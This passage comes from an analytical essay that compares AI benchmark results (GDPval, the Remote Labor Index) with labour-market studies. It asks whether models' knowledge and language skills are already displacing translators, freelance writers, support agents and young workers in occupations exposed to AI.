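Patwardhan and colleagues grouped experts' explanations of why four models lost. The researchers behind the Remote Labor Index did the same with about 400 evaluations, where one piece of work could have several faults. Neither group sorted the failures by the abilities that matter here, but their categories fit roughly as follows:

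| Test | Missing or wrong knowledge | Misreading or poor writing | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | Invented data, in some of every model's work | Failure to follow instructions, the main reason for Claude, Gemini and Grok; ignored reference data | Formatting, the main reason for GPT-5; miscalculations; missing files |
| Remote Labor Index, 2025 | No separate category | No separate category | Poor quality (46%), incomplete work (36%), corrupt or unusable files (18%), inconsistencies (15%) |

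Models often failed to follow instructions on GDPval, but a model can understand an instruction and still not carry it out. Gemini and Grok, for example, frequently promised a file and then didn't provide it, which is hard to attribute to poor reading comprehension. The frequency of these failures therefore doesn't establish that language limited the models more than knowledge did.

One experiment separates some of these causes. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it to turn its documents into images and inspect them before handing them in. It did so in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The prompt contained nothing about the professions in the test, so these failures came from not checking. GPT-5 had been losing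 about 61% of the time, however, and its win rate rose by only five percentage points, so most of its losses must have had other causes.

Results also varied by file type. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won much more often with spreadsheets than with plain text, and suggests that graders may reward attractive layout even when the content is no better. If so, the early results overstated how well the models knew the subject. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that plain text and formatted files come from different occupations, which may explain some of the gap. Still, plain text was a relative weakness in 2025, which counts against the view that models had mastered professional writing by then.

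Most of the failures on the Remote Labor Index have little to do with prose. Agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or several pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next. The researchers think many failures occurred because agents couldn't check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. Sehwag similarly says in Dunham's article that agents can manage parts of a project but can't reliably complete a whole one.

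However, missing knowledge may explain some of the failures labelled "poor quality". In one project, the agent had to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. The Center found Fable 5's version much better than earlier models' but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone were crude. Perhaps Fable 5 couldn't model better prongs, didn't look closely at the ones it had made, or lacked a jeweller's unwritten knowledge of what good prongs look like. The evaluators saw only the ring, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

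### What the gap between the two tests implies

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but satisfied the evaluators on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. The gap is surprising because both tests compare a model's work with a professional's.

Project length is probably not the main reason. The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes more than twice as long as the median public GDPval task, and on GDPval the 2025 models did worse on longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. The models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some long coding jobs in minutes.

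The grading may explain part of the gap. A GDPval grader judges which piece of work is better overall, so an excellent analysis can make up for an ugly chart. In Sehwag's example, a client who has ordered a window design won't pay for a beautiful one with the wrong dimensions. The client's standard is closer to the weakest-link rule and is more relevant to full automation.

The kind of work probably explains more. GDPval includes some video and design, but it leans towards reports, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index leans towards video, 3D models, graphic design, architecture, games and audio. This is partly deliberate. The researchers excluded business writing, advertising copy and content writing, the last because AI could already do many of those projects. They also excluded most legal work, mainly for privacy reasons. If a fifth of the projects had been writing jobs and Fable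 5 had passed 80% of them, its overall pass rate would have been about 29% instead of 15.8%.

The low scores on the Remote Labor Index are therefore weak evidence of whether models know enough or write well enough for office work. They do show that knowledge and language aren't sufficient for remote work in general, since GPT-5.5 had enough of both to compete with professionals on documents and still failed 94% of the projects. Neither test can show whether knowledge and language are *necessary*, because neither included a clever system that knew little.

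GDPval is the closer match for a claims office. Its results suggest that a strong model with a complete file and detailed instructions will usually produce a letter about as good as an experienced examiner's. This favours the view that models already have most of the general knowledge and language the work requires. But GDPval supplies the context an examiner would have to know or find out, and it leaves out the phone calls and the company's own software. A model could therefore win nearly every GDPval comparison and still need a colleague to explain what "hold" means on a file.

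## What has happened to jobs built on knowledge and language

If models can produce documents about as good as a professional's, people who write, translate or advise for a living should have noticed by now. Their jobs should be among the first affected if AI largely has the knowledge and language skill the work requires, and should have changed little if it still lacks them.

This is a rough test, because demand for workers can fall even when AI does the work less well than they do. A restaurant that used to pay for a translated menu may accept a clumsy machine translation because it is free. Demand for workers can also rise when AI is useful. Suppose AI lets each worker produce twice as much, and prices halve. If clients then buy three times as much, they need 50% more workers, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, they need 25% fewer.

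Job losses with other causes can be mistaken for the effects of AI. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. Remote work lets a client hire someone cheaper in another country, which looks much like losing the contract to a machine to the person who loses it. Slow adoption can make AI's potential effect on jobs look smaller, since a company can have access to a capable model for years before it changes how it works.

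Most researchers handle this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If translators' contracts fall by 12% after ChatGPT and building designers' contracts fall by 3%, the method attributes a fall of nine percentage points to ChatGPT. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT.

### Translators

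Machine translation affected translators long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States from 2010, when Google Translate came out as an app. Places that used it more had weaker translator employment, and the result held when they used a statistical technique meant to separate cause from coincidence. Writing about the study, Frey puts the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023, mostly jobs that were never created rather than layoffs.

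Google Translate was much worse than a professional translator in 2010, but demand for translators still suffered. So a shrinking occupation is poor evidence that AI has reached the level the job requires.

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) examined the added effect of ChatGPT on translators on a large freelance platform. They matched the translators with construction designers who had similar experience, pay and ratings, because ChatGPT could do little of the designers' work. Between May to October 2022 and January to October 2023, the number of translation jobs that translators accepted fell by 9.0% relative to the designers, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7%. In the same comparison for web developers, jobs rose by 6.4% and earnings by 66.5%.

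The direction of the earnings effects is believable, but 29.7% and 66.5% can't be read as ordinary percentages. Translators accepted no translation job in about 81% of their monthly records. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers must have added something to earnings before taking logs, which makes the result depend on the currency unit. If they added one, going from nothing to a $100 job raises log earnings by 4.6 when earnings are measured in dollars and by 9.2 when they're in cents.

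Things have since become worse for translators. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that new translation projects on the big online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. Translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical wage is below the economy-wide average for the first time.

The work has also changed, with many agencies now running a text through a machine and paying a person to correct the result. One agency cut its rate for subtitles from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched, so a translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. Another translator told the newspaper that checking machine output thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating from scratch. If that is typical, agencies are either paying too little for thorough checks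 or not getting them.

### Freelancers who sell skill

Translation is the extreme case in a broader study, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026). They followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each type of work on its exposure to AI, meaning the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time at the same quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

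After ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance translators, the most exposed category, fell by about 7.0% relative to a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the study, the gap was 9.6%. The average freelancer was about a third as exposed as translators, which implies a drop in demand of only about 2%.

The 7.0% figure slightly understates the loss for translators. Siddiq and Zhang measured the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts so that they could include people with none. For a freelancer with two contracts a quarter, a 7.0% drop takes that sum from 3 to 2.79, so contracts fall from 2 to 1.79, or by about 10%.

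Some of the lost work probably went to other people. The study includes only freelancers who had started a contract in 2022, so it excludes work that went to newcomers. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 312,143 freelancers on a leading platform, where newcomers joined in large numbers after ChatGPT while total contracts and earnings held steady. An established writer could lose a client to a newcomer who uses AI and charges less.

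Siddiq and Zhang mainly wanted to know whether clients still care about skill. For each quarter, they predicted every freelancer's contracts from the freelancer's self-description, credentials, reputation on the platform and hourly rate, and calculated how much each contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed category, the first three, which signal skill, contributed a combined 7.8% less over time, while the hourly rate contributed 1.1% more. Siddiq and Zhang think AI has narrowed the differences in quality between freelancers, so clients choose more by price.

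The 7.8% is weak evidence for this. As Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge, the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so at least one contribution had to fall when demand for translators fell. A profile also shows that its owner is a translator, so it would predict fewer contracts if clients needed fewer translators, even if they chose among them exactly as before.

Their follow-up tests are more convincing. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong signals of skill got more work than those with weak ones. That gap narrowed by 6.2% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, though only the 7.9% shift in the last four quarters is statistically clear. This is what you would expect if AI now supplies some of the knowledge that clients used to look for in a person.

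### What people ask ChatGPT and what they pay for

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared over 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork. The researchers all work for OpenAI or Upwork. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that AI changes freelance work without making freelancers unnecessary, so the figures deserve more weight than the interpretation.

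Content writing makes up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations but only about 1.3% of Upwork job posts. From early 2023 to early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. You would expect this if people now write their own product descriptions with ChatGPT instead of hiring someone.

In 43 of 63 categories, shares of Upwork posts changed as simple replacement by AI would predict. Work that was relatively common on ChatGPT lost share, or work that was relatively rare on ChatGPT gained share. The other 20 categories moved in the opposite direction. Results for advisory work were particularly mixed. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, financial planning lost about a fifth of its small share of posts, while corporate and contract law gained 0.49 percentage points and immigration law gained 0.41. Customer service also gained slightly, although people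 use ChatGPT for it a lot. Clients may want a lawyer to take responsibility for legal advice, even if a model could have drafted it.

Shares can also mislead, because a category loses share whenever the others grow faster, even if it is growing too. The study shows how client demand for each kind of work changed relative to other work, so it can't show how many freelancers lost their income.

### Customer-support agents

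The best-known workplace study of language work, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), found that AI made people more productive. It covered 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

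Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, in both speed and quality, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, which it could learn from recorded chats. This is some evidence that AI can learn know-how nobody has written down as rules, provided that know-how shows up in records.

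A person handled every chat in the study, with help from an assistant that predates ChatGPT, so the study is about augmentation. It doesn't show what happens to jobs. If the number of customer problems stays the same, resolving 15% more issues per hour means the company needs about 13% fewer working hours. The company could cut those hours by hiring fewer beginners, or it could hire more beginners because the assistant makes them useful sooner.

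### "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"

Recent American payroll data fit the more pessimistic view of beginners' job prospects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from the payroll company ADP, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while experienced workers' employment held steady.

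In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the shortfall at 19%. They follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at the same firms each month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. If it had also grown by 10% in the exposed occupations, it would have reached about 1.10 times its earlier level instead of 0.89, which is 19% lower.

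The 16% and 19% figures come from different calculations. The 16% was adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, and that adjustment turned out to be sensitive to how the researchers processed the data. The simpler method used for the 19% gives a shortfall of 15% in July 2025, so the shortfall grew by four points in eleven months.

The decline came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment did not fall in the same way in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves. The affected occupations include software development and customer support.

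### Why beginners might lose out first

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, sooner than tacit knowledge. A graduate who starts in an insurance claims office brings mostly codified knowledge, which a model has already learned from its training text. A colleague with fifteen years of experience also has tacit knowledge, such as which builders inflate their bills.

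To check this, they rated how much codified and tacit knowledge each occupation requires, basing the codified rating mainly on formal education and the tacit rating mainly on work experience and on-the-job training. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that require more codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that require more tacit knowledge.

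This explanation fits the rest of the evidence on what models know, but the check is weak. The codified result is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. The tacit result holds, but an occupation that requires long experience would probably favour experienced people anyway when jobs are scarce. Beginners are also the easiest to do without, because a firm unsure about the future can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

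### The dispute over the payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say plainly that their figures are descriptive and don't prove that AI caused the decline. They compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again after accounting for other differences between them. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind by this much:

| Accounting for | Gap in percentage points |
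|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates predates 2020 and may not fit the 2022 rises well. Adjusting for education halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

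It isn't clear whether researchers should adjust for education. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, adjusting removes a rival cause. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting also removes part of the effect they want to measure. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted ones.

The remote-work explanation is also unresolved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which used online professional profiles and job adverts and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires.

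Another objection is that exposed occupations began losing ground before ChatGPT appeared, after doing unusually well in the pandemic. Young workers in the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed fifth by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by late 2022. The other 17 came later and need another explanation, which could be AI or something else.

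The result is also much weaker outside ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, and the survey's figure could easily be zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps are similar, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. The decline therefore looks real in the industries where AI is most likely to matter, but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

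In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The study linked surveys on chatbot use to official employment records. Slow adoption can't fully explain the result, because most employers in exposed occupations already had chatbot initiatives. Instead, employers had rearranged the work and added tasks such as overseeing AI. The Danish findings may be compatible with those of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because the latter also find no general loss of jobs, and the Danish findings extend only to late 2024, when models were far weaker.

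Findings on pay also differ. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that the early effects were mainly higher wages rather than changes in employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed while base pay hardly did. Their pay data exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of income in exposed jobs.

### Language work and programming

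If models were good at code but poor at language, programmers should have suffered more than translators and writers. Early on, the opposite happened. The results for programmers have since become more mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers research that found falls in freelance posts for both groups, and Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports Upwork data on programmers' pay:

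| Measure | Translation and writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance jobs accepted, 2022 to 2023 (Qiao and colleagues) | Translators −9.0% | Web developers +6.4% |
| Freelance posts after ChatGPT (*AI and jobs* review) | Writing −30% | Software and web development −21% |
| Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 to early 2026 (Chin and colleagues) | Content writing −0.57 points | Web development −1.98 points, mobile development +2.27 points |
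| Pay | Subtitles at one agency −70% per minute (Financial Times) | Freelancers who code +11% since November 2022 (Axios) |

The two rows on jobs and posts show different results for programmers partly because they measure different things. Qiao and colleagues followed established web developers and compared them with construction designers, while the posts include work for anyone. The 11% rise in pay may also be smaller than it seems, because US prices rose by about 8% over the same period and it is unclear whether the figure is adjusted for inflation.

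In the most recent Upwork data, web development's share fell by more percentage points than any other category's, but mobile development's share rose by even more. Clients seem to be changing what kind of programming they buy rather than giving up on programmers. Content writing lost fewer points but started from a much smaller share, which shrank by almost a third in one year.

Qiao and colleagues explain the early contrast with a model in which AI reduces the amount of work that clients want from people but makes the remaining work cheaper for freelancers to do. While AI is fairly weak, each improvement helps freelancers because the saving outweighs the lost work. Past an "inflection point", this reverses and each improvement hurts them. On this account, translation had passed that point by 2023 but web development hadn't.

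They tested the idea on eleven more kinds of freelance work and on the release of GPT-4. Some kinds went from gaining to losing and none went the other way, as the model predicts. Two releases within a few months are a weak test, but the model gives a reason to doubt that programmers' early gains are permanent. The drop in hiring of young software developers may be a sign that part of the profession has also passed the point where gains turn into losses.

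The Financial Times instead explains the difference by which parts of programming and translation AI took over. Experienced programmers write less code by hand and spend more time deciding what to build and coordinating people and AI agents. Translators still do the checking, but AI has taken over the interesting part of their job, working out how to express a meaning in another language.

Another likely reason is that a translator needs little beyond the source text, which contains the meaning, and general knowledge of the two languages. A programmer has to know how a company's existing systems work and what the client really wants, and a model can't get much of that from public text. If this is right, AI affected translation early because translation relies on knowledge and language that models already have and on little private knowledge. A claims examiner's work lies somewhere between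 the two, since the refusal letter resembles a translator's work but the guidelines and the phone calls don't.

### Whether AI has fully automated an occupation

AI has not fully automated any of the occupations in these studies. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, total employment at the firms in the ADP data grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for all workers in the sample. Translators have lost much of their work and pay, but many remain, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that their jobs were proving hard to automate completely.

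According to the Financial Times, more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's translation. If the uncorrected translation is as good as the company requires, AI has fully automated that assignment. If the company has decided to accept mistakes, it has lowered its standard instead, but employment figures look the same in both cases.

An occupation can shrink a great deal without being fully automated. For example, the number of translators might fall by 80% if AI took over every routine contract and left people with only court documents, poetry and advertising slogans.
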